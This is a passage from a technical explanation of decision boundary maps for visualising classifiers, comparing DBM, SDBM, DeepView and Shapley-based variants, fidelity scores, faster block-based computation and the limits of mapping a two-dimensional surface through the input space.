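A pixel covers a small square of the chart, and its centre may not be typical of that square. The first DBM therefore used at least N samples per pixel. If N is 5 and two data points already fall in a pixel, the software picks three random positions within the pixel and converts them into classifier inputs. The pixel takes the hue of the most common label. If four of the five samples are labelled "sky" and one "path", the pixel gets the "sky" colour, and the agreement is 4/5 = 0.8. Lower agreement makes the colour greyer, so boundaries appear as pale bands.

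Each pixel's brightness also depended on its number of samples, to show where the map was based on more data. In a test with the digits 0 and 1, Rodrigues and colleagues varied N from 1 to 15 and the chart from 50 by 50 to 500 by 500 pixels. The zones changed only slightly, although finer grids showed more detail along the boundaries. The confusion bands became clearer as N grew, because a pixel with only one sample cannot contain conflicting predictions.

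Sampling in this way was slow with iLAMP, so the early software sampled blocks larger than a pixel and coloured each block by majority vote, which made the edges of the zones jagged. Maps that use a faster inverse projection usually take one sample per pixel at full resolution and use the classifier's own confidence to show uncertainty.

### Drawing confidence

The usual way to show a classifier's confidence is to darken pixels where the winning label has a low probability. A zone then looks bright in the middle and dark near its edges. Brightness shows only how sure the classifier is, so a bright pixel may still have the wrong label, as with the lender's applicant who had forty years in the job.

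*SDBM* (Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues, 2022) used brightness to compare four classifiers on phone-sensor recordings of six activities, such as walking and climbing stairs. The random forest's map had an isolated dark zone that the other three maps lacked, and the researchers inferred that this zone was probably wrong. In maps of news articles, all four classifiers had the same zone in a corner with no training data, but only the support vector machine was confident there, which they also judged a likely mistake. These suspicions are reasonable, but three classifiers can share an error, and nobody checked the labels of real inputs from either area.

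*DeepView* instead draws the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p·log p, which takes all labels into account. Suppose a classifier with ten labels gives the winning label a probability of 0.5. If one rival label has the other 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If the other nine labels share it equally, the entropy is 1.79. A map that used only the winning probability would show both cases with the same brightness.

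The colours can also show agreement between classifiers. Espadoto and colleagues ran nine classifiers on every pixel of maps of the digits 1 and 7, using blue and red for the two labels and paler colours where the classifiers disagreed. On the UMAP chart, the classifiers disagreed inside the wide gap between the two groups, although such a gap would suggest an easy problem. On the t-SNE chart, the groups were closer together, but the boundary was sharp.

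### SDBM: one network for both directions

DBM builds its inverse after the projection is finished, so the inverse has to work with positions that are already fixed. Supervised Decision Boundary Maps (SDBM) trains the projection and its inverse together, using an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input to a few numbers and is trained to rebuild the input from them. SDBM compresses each input to two numbers, which give its position on the map. The first half of the network is P and the second half is P⁻¹.

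An ordinary autoencoder minimises only the error in rebuilding the input, which does not encourage it to keep the labels apart on the map. SDBM adds a second term:

loss = (error in rebuilding the input) + (error in predicting the label)

To reduce the second term, the network has to place points so that their labels are easy to predict from their positions, which pulls the classes into separate groups. Oliveira and colleagues' maps use the dataset's true labels, so the layout reflects the data and the classifier supplies only the colours.

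The SDBM paper compared SDBM with a DBM that used UMAP and iLAMP. With two types of clothing, both produced two clean zones. With ten types of clothing and on the phone recordings, the DBM maps broke up into coloured specks, while SDBM's zones were large and smooth. The researchers argue that the specks cannot be real for logistic regression, because its boundaries are flat and cannot change direction so often. This is a good argument against those DBM maps, but it doesn't show that SDBM's maps are right, since a method can produce smooth zones whatever the classifier does.

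For 500 features and a map of 300 by 300 pixels, SDBM took about 7 seconds and DBM about 5 minutes. Most of the difference probably comes from iLAMP. When Wang later timed SDBM against a DBM with NNinv, both took about 10 seconds for a map of 250 by 250 pixels.

### DeepView: a distance that includes the classifier's output

DeepView brings the classifier into the projection itself. It considers two inputs to be far apart if they have different features, or if the classifier's output changes on the way from one to the other. Both changes are measured in small steps along the straight line between the inputs x and y. With K steps, the points on the line are

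zₖ = (1 − k/K)·x + (k/K)·y

and the distance is

d(x, y) ≈ Σₖ [(1 − λ)·d_JS(f(zₖ₋₁), f(zₖ)) + λ·‖zₖ₋₁ − zₖ‖]

where the sum runs from k = 1 to K. Here f returns the probabilities of all labels instead of only the winning one. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the features count, and the researchers used 0.65. The Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS measures how different two sets of probabilities p and q are. It compares both with their average m:

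d_JS(p, q) = √(½·Σ p·log(p/m) + ½·Σ q·log(q/m))

The steps matter because two inputs can have the same label but lie in different zones. Suppose two inputs at a distance of 1 each have a 0.9 probability of being a ship, and the image halfway between them has a 0.9 probability of being a car. If DeepView compared only the two ends, it would find no change in the classifier's output, and the distance would be 0.65·1 = 0.65. With two steps, the output changes from ship to car and back. Each change adds a d_JS of 0.61, so the distance is 0.35·1.21 + 0.65 = 1.07. DeepView will therefore try to place the two ships further apart.

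The straight line approximates the shortest path between the inputs, which the full definition uses to measure distance. That path might go round the car zone, but finding it takes too much computation. The balance between the two parts also depends on the units of the features. Each step can add at most 0.83 to the classifier's part, while the other part grows if we multiply all the features by ten, so λ = 0.65 can give a different balance on different datasets.

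UMAP turns these distances into positions. For the inverse, DeepView swaps the roles of the data and the chart in UMAP's own objective and looks for the input whose similarities to the data match those of the position. The approximate solution is a weighted average:

P⁻¹(y) = Σᵢ (wᵢ(y)/σᵢ)·θᵢ / Σᵢ (wᵢ(y)/σᵢ)

The weight wᵢ(y) falls as y moves away from the dot of data point i, and σᵢ adjusts for how dense the data are around that point. The vectors θᵢ correspond to the three applicants in the lender example, but DeepView fits them so that the average at each dot is close to the original input. The inverse is therefore a radial basis function method and, like the others, it blends images.

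The researchers tested the method on a network with a hidden flaw. They added a small pattern to some training images of clothing and changed those images' labels, so that the network learned to give the wrong label whenever the pattern appeared. It still labelled 90% of clean test images correctly. They then drew a map of 600 test images, 20 of which carried the pattern. Part of the trousers zone lay unexpectedly close to the bags. When the researchers looked at the inputs behind the pixels there, they found that the network was labelling bags with a pattern in the top right corner as trousers.

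As on a slice, the user can look at the full input for every pixel. But the researchers knew about the flaw and included the patterned images themselves. Someone who didn't suspect the flaw would probably have only clean images to project, so the map might contain no pixel with the pattern.

### Comparing the three methods

| | DBM | SDBM | DeepView |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Any, often UMAP or t-SNE | First half of an autoencoder | UMAP with its own distance |
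| Inverse | NNinv (earlier iLAMP) | Second half of the autoencoder | Weighted average of fitted inputs |
| What shapes the layout | Features | Features and true labels | Features and classifier's output |
| Same layout for every classifier | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row matters when comparing classifiers. DBM and SDBM can draw two classifiers on the same layout, so a reader can attribute differences between the maps to the classifiers. In DeepView the dots also move, which makes the differences harder to trace.

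Wang mapped the same data and classifiers with all three methods and found that each method had its own style. SDBM's zones were long and radiated from the centre like a star, DeepView's were rounded blobs, and DBM's were irregular, with islands where there were no data. These styles persisted across datasets and classifiers, so a reader should not take a star shape or a blob as a property of the classifier.

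Wang recommends using DBM if a particular projection is already known to suit the data, and ruling out DeepView if speed or smoothness matters. Quality scores can be used to choose among the remaining methods. Newer methods vary the procedure further. Watkin and colleagues, for example, build the map in Shapley space, where each coordinate is one feature's contribution to the classifier's output.

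### What a map costs

A map of 500 by 500 pixels requires 250,000 runs each of the inverse projection and the classifier. At one millisecond per input, the classifier runs take about four minutes, or about 21 minutes with five samples per pixel. Doubling the map's width and height quadruples the time. Neural networks can process many inputs at once, which shortens the wait, but maps of slow classifiers still take a long time to draw.

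Before DeepView draws anything, it also has to compute the distance between every pair of data points, and each distance takes several runs of the classifier. The 600 clothing images form 179,700 pairs, and computing their distances took around 90 seconds on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. With 5,000 images there are 12.5 million pairs, 70 times as many, which at the same speed would take about an hour and three-quarters.

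Wang's measurements are of the same order. Preparing DeepView for a support vector machine with 5,000 data points and 500 features took over 2.7 hours, and the software failed on maps larger than 150 by 150 pixels. SDBM needed less than 10 seconds of training on average. DeepView's designers suggest that approximate methods could avoid computing the distance between every pair of points, as UMAP does with ordinary distances. Until such methods are available, users have to work with a few hundred data points, so large parts of the map are based on little data.

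### Computing fewer pixels

Most pixels in a decision map have the same colour as their neighbours, so running the classifier on each of them is largely wasted effort. Wang, Cristian Grosu and Alexandru Telea developed a faster method in 2024 and 2025 that concentrates on the boundaries:

1. Divide the map into 32 by 32 blocks and find the label at the centre of each.
2. Compare each block with the blocks above, below, left and right of it.
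3. If all the labels match, fill the whole block with that colour.
4. If any label differs, split the block into four and find the label at the centre of each part.
5. Repeat until every remaining block either matches its neighbours or is a single pixel.

The software splits large blocks first, and among blocks of equal size it starts with those that have the most neighbours with different labels. The map is therefore roughly right everywhere even if someone stops the software early.

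An ideal case is a map of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with one vertical boundary. The first step runs the classifier 1,024 times. The boundary has a column of blocks on each side, so 64 blocks split into 256, then 128 of those split into 512, and so on down to single pixels. The total is 8,960 runs, compared with 1,048,576 for classifying every pixel. At 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, classifying every pixel takes four times as many runs, but the fast method takes only about twice as many because the length of the boundary doubles.

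Real maps have more and longer boundaries, so the gains are smaller. Wang reports a typical speed-up of about five times, and more than ten times in a test on handwritten digits with maps of up to 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. With iLAMP, the method was only one to two times as fast, because the many jagged edges in iLAMP's maps forced it to split so many blocks.

The fast maps were nearly identical to the full ones, with at most eight wrong labels among the 65,536 pixels of a 256 by 256 map. Tests with six classifiers on three datasets also showed only a few wrong pixels per map, even for decision trees, which produce noisy maps. But the method assumes that zones are wider than the initial blocks, which are about 16 pixels across on a 500 by 500 map. A smaller island that contains no block centre can vanish. When looking for small islands, it is safer to start with smaller blocks or compute the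 full map.

Two alternatives did worse than the block method. One used the classifier's confidence to estimate where the boundary crosses a block and split the block there. It was about as accurate but slower, because a block could split into as many as nine parts. The other computed the confidence for every label on a coarse grid, interpolated between the grid points, and gave each pixel the label with the highest interpolated confidence. It was as fast but put 1.5% of the pixels in the wrong zone, all of them along the boundaries, where confidence changes too quickly for interpolation.

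The block method also works for maps of quantities that vary smoothly, such as the distance from each pixel's input to the nearest decision boundary or training point. These maps have no labels to compare, so the software splits a block when its value differs from its neighbours' by more than a threshold. This made computing the maps up to about ten times faster at 512 by 512 pixels. The speed-up is especially useful for distances to the boundary, because each pixel needs a search for the smallest change to its input that alters the label.

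## Measuring whether a decision map agrees with the classifier

The software colours each pixel of a decision map by running the classifier on the input assigned to that pixel, so the colour is right for that input. But the input may be wrong for the pixel's position. If a pixel lies among pictures of boots but the inverse projection gives it a blend of a boot and a high heel, its colour shows the classifier's label for the blend. Most measures of a map's fidelity therefore test the projection and its inverse. *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models* (Wang, Machado and Telea, 2023) defines a set of these measures and uses it to compare DBM, SDBM and DeepView.

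### Scores at the data points

A round trip takes a data point x to its position on the map and back to the input space, which gives P⁻¹(P(x)). Data consistency is the share of data points that keep their label on this trip:

data consistency = share of data points x with f(P⁻¹(P(x))) = f(x)

One measure of agreement is the share of dots that lie on a pixel of their own colour when each dot is coloured by the classifier's label. Projecting an input onto the map and back may distort it, but this lowers the score only if the label changes.

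Map accuracy replaces the classifier's label for x with the true label y:

map accuracy = share of data points x with f(P⁻¹(P(x))) = y

Data consistency measures a map's fidelity better than map accuracy does, because map accuracy mixes the map's errors with the classifier's. A perfectly faithful map of a classifier that is right 60% of the time has a data consistency of 100% but a map accuracy of 60%. The two kinds of error can also cancel. If the classifier mislabels a boot as a sandal but labels the picture a boot after the round trip, map accuracy goes up even though the map disagrees with the classifier.

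An inverse projection that interpolates between data points can have perfect data consistency without drawing the boundary in the right place. In the lender's map, an applicant's weight grows without limit as a pixel approaches that applicant's dot, so the inverse returns the applicant's own features there. Data consistency is therefore 100% whether the weights fall with the distance or with its square. But the boundary lies 0.26 of the way from applicant A's dot to the pixel we worked through in the first case, and 0.71 of the way in the second. Held-out points provide a harder test, but they require a projection that can place new points, which t-SNE cannot do.

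Both scores also cover very little of the map. A 500 by 500 map has 250,000 pixels, and 10,000 data points lie on at most 4% of them. People draw a decision map instead of a scatterplot to see the other 96%, which these scores do not test.

### Scores for every pixel

Pixel consistency starts the round trip from a pixel p:

pixel consistency = share of pixels p with f(P⁻¹(P(P⁻¹(p)))) = f(P⁻¹(p))

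The software turns each pixel into an input, projects that input as if it were a new data point, turns the resulting position into a second input, and compares the classifier's labels for the two inputs. A low score means the projection would often have put the made-up inputs in a different zone.

Class stability measures how long a pixel keeps its label over up to ten repeated trips between the map and the input space. A pixel that keeps its label for four trips scores 0.4, and the map's score is the average over all pixels. Repeating the trip matters to people who use a map to create new training examples, because they may go back and forth several times and the errors can build up.

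Pixel consistency and class stability compare the map only with itself. A PCA map of the two hollow spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 0.8 and 1.2 and a decision boundary at radius 1, scores perfectly on both. This is because the inverse puts every pixel on a plane through the centre, and projecting that input returns the same pixel. But the points of both spheres cluster in the middle of the chart, where the map has the inner sphere's colour. Practically every point of the outer sphere therefore lies in the wrong zone, and data consistency is about 50%.

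### Gradients and distances

Three other measures give each pixel its own value, which the software can draw as a separate image. The gradient of the inverse projection measures how much the input changes from one pixel to the next:

Gₓ(p) = ½ · (P⁻¹(p + (1, 0)) − P⁻¹(p − (1, 0)))

G(p) = √(‖Gₓ(p)‖² + ‖Gᵧ(p)‖²)

Gᵧ is the same difference in the vertical direction. If the pixels to the left and right of p had the features of applicants A (2, 2, 0) and B (8, 2, 3), the input would change by 6.7 over two pixels, and Gₓ would have length 3.35. Where the gradient is large, adjacent pixels represent distant inputs, so the map's fine details are doubtful. A small gradient does not show that the map is reliable, because an inverse that returned the same input for every pixel would have a gradient of zero.

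The distance to the true boundary is the size of the smallest change to the pixel's input that alters its label:

B(p) = min ‖Δx‖ such that f(P⁻¹(p) + Δx) ≠ f(P⁻¹(p))

For the lender's classifier, this distance is |z| divided by the length of the weights. The pixel we worked through has inputs of 3 years, an income of 2.5 and 0.5 repaid loans, so z = 1.5 and the distance is 1.5/√14 = 0.40. Other classifiers need a search to find the distance. Wang, Machado and Telea used DeepFool, an algorithm that uses the classifier's derivatives to approximate the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and ran it only on logistic regression.

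The distance to the nearest training point is

N(p) = min ‖P⁻¹(p) − x‖ over all training points x

Of the three applicants, A is nearest to the same pixel, at a distance of 1.22. That is three times the distance to the boundary, so the pixel's colour depends on how the classifier extrapolates. The distances depend on the units of the features and don't measure whether an input is realistic.

### Three methods on four datasets

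Wang, Machado and Telea trained logistic regression, a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine on 5,000 samples from each of four datasets. Using three mapping methods would have given 48 combinations, but DeepView failed to run with the support vector machine on any of the datasets, which left 44.

| Dataset | Features | Highest scores overall | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
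| Phone recordings of activities | 561 | SDBM and DeepView | DBM slightly lower |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | DBM | Both lower |
| Pictures of clothing | 784 | SDBM | DeepView close at the data points, much lower across all pixels |
| Reuters news reports | 5,000 | DeepView | SDBM in between, DBM failed |

No method was best throughout. The researchers had no obvious reason to favour DeepView on the Reuters reports, because Telea helped design both DBM and SDBM. DBM's success on the digits is more surprising, because DBM is the only one of the three methods that arranges the points without using labels or the classifier's output. The researchers attribute its failure on the news reports to the number of features. That is plausible, but the reports were also the only text dataset, so the results cannot show whether the cause was the number of features or the fact that the data was text.

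Scores also depended on the classifier. The random forest's maps scored lower than the other classifiers' maps on nearly every measure, especially for digits, although the forest was about as accurate. A forest splits on one feature at a time, so small errors in a round trip may be more likely to change its votes.

All three methods scored lower on held-out points than on training points, except on the phone recordings. DeepView had the largest drop, so anyone who judged it on the training points alone would have overrated it.

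The average gradient was useless for comparing the methods. To put it on a common scale, the researchers divided it by the largest gradient in any of the maps and subtracted the result from 1. DeepView's maps had such sharp peaks that almost every map scored close to 1. The gradients were more informative when drawn as images. DeepView's peaks formed lines between clusters, where the inverse projection jumps from one group of inputs to another. SDBM's maps were the smoothest, and DBM's were more complicated but had no jumps.

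SDBM nevertheless had the worst class stability. Even on an easy synthetic dataset of five separate clusters with 100 features, where all three methods put every held-out point in the right zone, SDBM had wider unstable areas around its boundaries than DBM and DeepView. On the real data, unstable pixels in DBM and DeepView tended to change label on the first round trip, whereas SDBM's changed gradually until only the most robust labels were left.

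The other measures help to judge the islands in DBM's maps that contain no data points. Many of these islands had low class stability, and even the pixels in their middle lay close to a true decision boundary. One region of the phone-recording map was also very far from any training point. The classifier gives the inputs behind these pixels the labels shown, but the projection would have put those inputs elsewhere, so the islands are weak evidence of how the classifier treats realistic data. One possible cause is that the map is square and the scatterplot is not, so the inverse projection has to extrapolate into the empty parts.

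In SDBM's map of clothing, the inverse projection turned one zone into points far from the training data, although a whole cluster of dots lay there. It therefore did not reproduce the pictures those dots represent. Data consistency may not reveal this fault, because the classifier may still give a distorted picture the original's label.

The researchers then added two larger neural networks and TabNet, a network designed for tabular data. The larger networks had more complicated boundaries on the maps, probably because they overfitted. On the clothing data, TabNet had low accuracy, but its DBM map had fairly high data and pixel consistency. Measuring the map's accuracy against the true labels would have made it look bad, even though it represented the classifier fairly well.

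### Replacing the features with Shapley values

Watkin and colleagues tried to improve DBM by running t-SNE on each feature's contribution to the classifier's output, computed for every data point, instead of on the features. They then train NNinv to turn positions in the projection into the original features, which the classifier needs as input, and colour the pixels as usual.

They measure the contributions with Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value compares the classifier's output with and without that feature, averaged over subsets of the other features. If the score is linear and the features are independent, it equals the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose the lender's average applicant has four years in the job, an income of 3 and one repaid loan, which gives z = 5. Applicant A, with two years, an income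 of 2 and no repaid loans, has z = −2. A's Shapley values are −2, −2 and −3, which add up to −7, the difference between A's score and the average applicant's.

If the lender also recorded shoe size and the classifier gave it a weight of 0, the Shapley value of shoe size would be 0 for everyone, and applicants who differed only in shoe size would share a position. Two photographs of the digit 2 in different colours are far apart when compared pixel by pixel, but their Shapley values are close if the network treats them alike.

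Exact calculation is impossible for images, since a colour photograph of 28 by 28 pixels has 2,352 features and therefore 2²³⁵² subsets. Watkin and colleagues used an approximation that averages over 100 sample images. It still took about 21 hours for the SVHN photographs of house numbers, 16 for MNIST's handwritten digits, and 5 for CIFAR-4, which consists of 24,000 photographs of airplanes, cats, deer and ships. They report the share of data points in the correct zone:

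| Dataset | Classifier's accuracy | Ordinary DBM | DBM with Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| SVHN | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-4 | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

The paper lists 96.8% for the ordinary MNIST map in its table but 95.8% in its text. This report uses the table's figure, though the Shapley map scores lower than both.

Watkin and colleagues call their score map accuracy, but they compute it with predicted labels, so it corresponds to data consistency in the 2023 study. On SVHN, the classifier's accuracy is 95.3% and the map's agreement with the classifier is 85.4%. If both figures applied to the same photographs, the classifier would be right and the round trip would keep its label for at least 95.3 + 85.4 − 100 = 80.7% of them. For at least 95.3 − 85.4 = 9.9%, the classifier would be right but the map would change the label. Map accuracy with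 true labels would therefore lie between 80.7% and 90.1%, compared with the reported agreement of 85.4%.

On SVHN, agreement rose from 28.7% to 86.2% using 10,000 photographs rather than the whole dataset, and the calculation took about three hours. The results on CIFAR-4 were weaker. Both maps stayed below 50%, where a map in a single colour would score about 25%. On the Shapley map, only 16% of the airplanes lay in the airplane zone, although the scatterplot showed a large cluster of them. The ship zone contained 94% of the ships, but only a third of the points in it were ships. An early attempt on the full CIFAR-10, with ten labels, gave agreement below 20%.

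Even the good SVHN map makes the zone for the digit 1 too large. The zone holds 97% of the 1s, but 22% of its points have other labels. Next to this zone, the scatterplot showed a wide band of 3s where the map showed a narrow one. Watkin and colleagues attribute this difference to dots covering each other in the scatterplot. The 22% suggests that the map is at least partly responsible, because it colours as 1s some photographs that the classifier labels otherwise.

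The map was still useful to them, since it led them to filter the 3s and 7s and so to the 1.3% gain in accuracy. It showed three zones for the digit 3 (light, grey and dark), where the scatterplot suggested two. Their filter keeps only the edges in an image. They do not specify whether they also filtered the test images of 3s and 7s. If they did, the missing colour would mark an image as a 3 or a 7, which could account for some or all of the gain.

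### Is a tidier map a truer one?

Watkin and colleagues also argue that their SVHN map is better because its zones are compact, as expected from a simple network. Oliveira and colleagues defended SDBM's smooth zones for logistic regression in a similar way. The argument is weaker for neural networks, because the slices by Somepalli and colleagues showed that the zones of some networks really do break up into small patches.

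A decision map, like a scatterplot, may look clean because of how the projection method used labels or the classifier's output to arrange the points. For example, if a projection put the points for each predicted label in a separate disc, the scatterplot would be perfectly tidy even if the classifier assigned labels at random.

Data consistency would be low for the random classifier. Each disc would contain the same mixture of images, so the inverse would return much the same blend everywhere, and with ten labels only about a tenth of the points would keep their labels. With a good classifier, the inverse could return a typical 3 in the disc for 3s, and consistency might be close to 100%. Which zones touch each other would still depend only on how we laid out the discs, so high consistency rules out only some empty maps.

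The Shapley results show that a tidier map can agree less with the classifier. On CIFAR-4, the Shapley map separated the classes better and had less fragmented zones than the ordinary map, but its agreement was five percentage points lower. Agreement was also five points lower on MNIST, and the tidier map agreed better only on SVHN. SDBM, the smoothest method in the 2023 comparison, was also the least stable.

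Filtering the data has a similar risk. Rodrigues and colleagues used a measure of projection quality to remove badly placed points before building the inverse projection, which gets rid of many islands. But some islands are real, and a filter may remove some of the points that reveal them.

Watkin and colleagues answer doubts about validity by pointing out that a decision map always shows a surface through the input space. *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (Wang and Telea, 2024) confirmed this for the inverse projections it tested. They argue that using Shapley values changes which surface the map shows, but the classifier still labels the input behind every pixel, so the new map is as valid as the old one. The argument is correct, but it applies equally to the fragmented SVHN map, whose islands also show labels the classifier gives to actual inputs, so the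 case for the new map has to rest on its agreement with the data.

The images behind Watkin and colleagues' maps were of poor quality. On SVHN, the Shapley version returned digits with muted colours but clearer shapes, while the ordinary version kept the colours but in one case turned a 2 into a 3. On CIFAR-4, the images from both versions were unrecognisable apart from the faint shapes of some deer. Watkin and colleagues defend these images by arguing that a map should capture the classifier's behaviour rather than reproduce the data, and that inputs further from the data are better for exploring that behaviour.

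The 2023 study, which Telea also co-wrote, treats distance from the training data as a warning sign. The earlier view is more convincing for a reader who wants to know how the classifier treats real photographs, because the label of an unrecognisable image is a poor predictor of the label of the photograph at the same point on the map.

### Does the map change when the data do?

Researchers can also check whether a map stays similar when the data changes slightly. In *Stability Analysis of Supervised Decision Boundary Maps*, Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues (2023) altered the classifiers' training data in various ways and amounts and found that SDBM's maps were stable. To their knowledge, nobody had tested the stability of a comparable method.

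Stability is desirable only if the classifier has not changed much, because a faithful map should change when new training data change the classifier's boundaries. SDBM produced star-shaped zones on every dataset in the 2023 comparison, so part of its stability may come from the method rather than the classifier. A more informative test would compare the change in the map to the fraction of held-out inputs whose predicted labels change when the classifier is retrained.

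A stable map can still disagree with the maps that other methods draw. Wang and Telea report in *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* that different inverse projections give significantly different maps of the same model.

### Layers that mark the unreliable parts

Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2024), in *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps*, point out that the SDBM tests covered one method and used artificial noise. They studied mislabelled training examples instead, and added layers to the map to show where a reader should be careful. Their main example is a neural network that classifies handwritten digits, mapped with t-SNE and NNinv. The network's confidence was close to 1 almost everywhere except right beside the boundaries, so the interiors of all the zones look equally reliable on a map that shows only confidence.

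The distance to the true boundary, by contrast, varied a lot within zones, and some entire zones that looked solid on the map were close to a boundary in the input space. DeepFool originally handled one input at a time, but Machado and colleagues adapted it to process thousands at once. This let them compute the distance layer for a map of 300 by 300 pixels in under a second.

To test whether these fragile zones matter, they picked ten pixels in one of them, gave the corresponding inputs a wrong label, added them to the 5,000 training images and retrained the network. The zones changed visibly. In one test, the zone for the digit 9 grew until it cut two other zones apart.

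The inverse projection stayed close to the training data throughout the zone for the digit 1, even in parts without any dots, probably because people write 1s in much the same way. Along the border between the 2s and the 6s, it was far from the training data, but the network was still confident. Wang concludes from this example that the size of a zone on the map does not indicate its size in the input space. A variant of this distance layer measures the distance to the nearest training point with the same label as the pixel, which shows whether any nearby training data supports the label.

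The other layers use derivatives:

- Space expansion is the size of the derivative of P⁻¹ with respect to the position on the map. It serves the same purpose as the gradient G but is exact, so it shows finer detail. High values deep inside a zone are harmless, but high values near a boundary mean that its position on the map may mislead.
- Sensitivity to a label c is the size of the derivative of the score for c with respect to the input. Where it is high, a few wrongly labelled examples should be enough to create a new zone for c.
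- Class variability is the size of the derivative of all the scores with respect to the position on the map. It shows where the classifier's scores change quickly even though the label stays the same.

Machado and colleagues checked the sensitivity layer by retraining the classifier with mislabelled images. Ten in a region of high sensitivity visibly changed the map, while a hundred in a region of low sensitivity barely did. This is better evidence than most in this field, because they used the layer to predict how retraining would affect the classifier and then tested the prediction. But they judged the result by eye, from one region of each kind, on a map that may itself distort the change.

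The layers require a differentiable classifier and a differentiable inverse projection, so they cannot be used with random forests. They show where a map is distorted but do not correct the distortion, so a poor projection still gives a poor map.

In a larger test, Machado and colleagues used the map to attack a classifier of small colour photographs. They took inputs from pixels of the map near the decision boundaries, labelled them all class 0, and added them to 5,000 training examples. Adding 100 of these inputs lowered accuracy on test images by 1.3 percentage points, and adding 250 lowered it by 2.2.

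They then looked at the attack from the defender's side. Someone who suspects that new training data contain such examples can place them on the map and see whether they crowd around the boundaries. t-SNE cannot place new points, so Machado and colleagues search for the position whose inverse is closest to the new input x:

P̂(x) = the position z that minimises ‖P⁻¹(z) − x‖²

This makes it possible to test a t-SNE map on held-out points. It would not help with pixel consistency, because a pixel's own input always matches that pixel perfectly, so any map would score 100%. In the attack example, all the added points lay very close to the true boundaries, including some that looked further away on the plain map.

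The defence therefore worked on an attack that the researchers built from the same kind of map. The evidence for the attack is also thin. When they added 250 examples, accuracy on class 0 rose by 3.7 points. They attribute this rise partly to chance variation between training runs, which could also explain some of the falls in other classes. They did not compare the attack with adding the same number of randomly chosen mislabelled images, so the test does not show that the map helped them pick more damaging ones.

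## Why a decision map shows only one surface

A decision map shows how the classifier behaves on only one curved surface inside the input space, although it can look like a picture of the whole space. The scores and layers that mark a map's unreliable parts also apply only to inputs on that surface.

### How a flat image becomes a surface

Call the two coordinates of a position on the map u and v. If the inverse projection is smooth, a short step of length a to the right and b upwards changes the input by approximately

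a·Pᵤ + b·Pᵥ

Pᵤ and Pᵥ are the rates at which the input changes as u and v increase, respectively. Each is a list of n numbers, but because there are only two lists, short steps from a pixel lead only to inputs on a plane, however large n is. Across the whole map, the inputs form a surface that can bend and fold but has at most two dimensions.

A decision boundary is where the classifier's two highest scores are equal. On the surface shown by a decision map, this condition is one equation in two unknowns, u and v, so its solutions ordinarily form a curve. The lines on the map therefore mark where the surface cuts through the true boundary. For images of 784 pixels, the boundary has 783 dimensions, and the map shows a few curves in it.

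Suppose the lender's inverse projection maps the position (u, v) to an applicant with u years in the job, an income of v and u²/12 repaid loans, because long-serving applicants have usually repaid more. The classifier's boundary, x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ = 8, then appears on the map as the curve u + 2v + u²/4 = 8, which passes through (0, 4), (2, 2.5) and (4, 0). The classifier's boundary is flat, so the bend comes entirely from the surface. At (2, 2) the map has the colour for "will not repay", since the input there has a third of a repaid loan and z = −1. An applicant with the same years and income but two repaid loans has z = 4 and gets the other label. No pixel represents that applicant, because they are not on the surface.

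With three features, one can draw the surface that a map shows. Wang trained a logistic regression on six clusters in a three-feature space, one cluster per label, and mapped every pixel of a DBM, an SDBM and a DeepView map back into that space. The classifier's zones are solid regions there, but the pixels of each map formed a thin sheet stretched between the data points. The DBM map lacked the boundary between two of the zones because the sheet did not reach it. Two zones that touch in the input space can therefore appear on a map without a common border.

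### Why the dimension needed measuring

Wang and Telea point out in their 2024 study that continuity alone does not guarantee that a flat image produces only a surface. In 1890 Giuseppe Peano described a continuous curve that passes through every point of a square, and similar constructions can spread a surface through a solid region. The argument with Pᵤ and Pᵥ fails for Peano's curve because the curve is so jagged that it has no rate of change.

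The known inverse projections consist of smooth or piecewise smooth steps, so they cannot fill a region in this way. But a smooth surface can still be tightly crumpled, like a sheet of paper squeezed into a ball. At the resolution of an ordinary map, a sufficiently crumpled surface would pass close to most inputs in the region. We cannot tell from the geometric argument how crumpled the surfaces of real decision maps are.

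### Comparing maps with the true zones

Wang and Telea first looked at a case where they could draw the whole input space. They took three of the four Iris measurements for 100 flowers of two species, which a flat boundary cannot quite separate, and trained six classifiers on them: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, a neural network, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They ran each classifier on a grid of 150 × 150 × 150 points, about 3.4 million inputs, and drew the two zones as translucent solids with the boundary between them. They added the surfaces of the DBM, SDBM and DeepView maps to the same drawing.

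All three surfaces passed through the cloud of flowers and cut the true boundary roughly at right angles. This is a good angle for seeing where the boundary is, but each surface met it only along a thin line. The decision tree gave one species two separate blocks, one at the top of the space and one at the bottom. Only the DBM map showed two zones for that species. A reader of the SDBM or DeepView map would have concluded that the tree gave the species only one block.

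DBM lost this advantage in a 2025 follow-up. Wang and Telea repeated the comparison with six inverse projections and replaced DBM's usual projection, UMAP, with multidimensional scaling (MDS), which places the dots so that the distances between them match the distances between inputs as closely as possible. None of the six maps showed the tree's two separate zones. Apparently, rearranging the same 100 dots was enough to move the surface away from one of the blocks.

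Maps can also show zones that do not exist. Logistic regression has one flat boundary and therefore two zones, but its DeepView map had a jagged boundary and disconnected patches. So did a map made with iLAMP, which interpolates between nearby data points. If a map's rippled surface crosses a flat boundary ten times, the map shows eleven stripes. In 2024 Wang and Telea concluded that decision maps capture global properties of the boundary quite well, such as whether it is smooth. The 2025 results support this only for maps whose surface is smooth.

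### Measuring the dimension of a map

With more than three features, nobody can draw the surface, so Wang and Telea estimated its intrinsic dimension. In 2024 they used this procedure:

1. Take a point and find its 120 nearest neighbours.
2. Find the perpendicular directions along which these neighbours vary, as PCA does, and compute each direction's share of the variance.
3. Starting with the largest share, count how many directions it takes to exceed 95%.
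4. Repeat for every point and average the counts.

If the shares are 60%, 30%, 6% and 4%, for example, the first two add up to 90% and the first three to 96%, so the estimate is 3.

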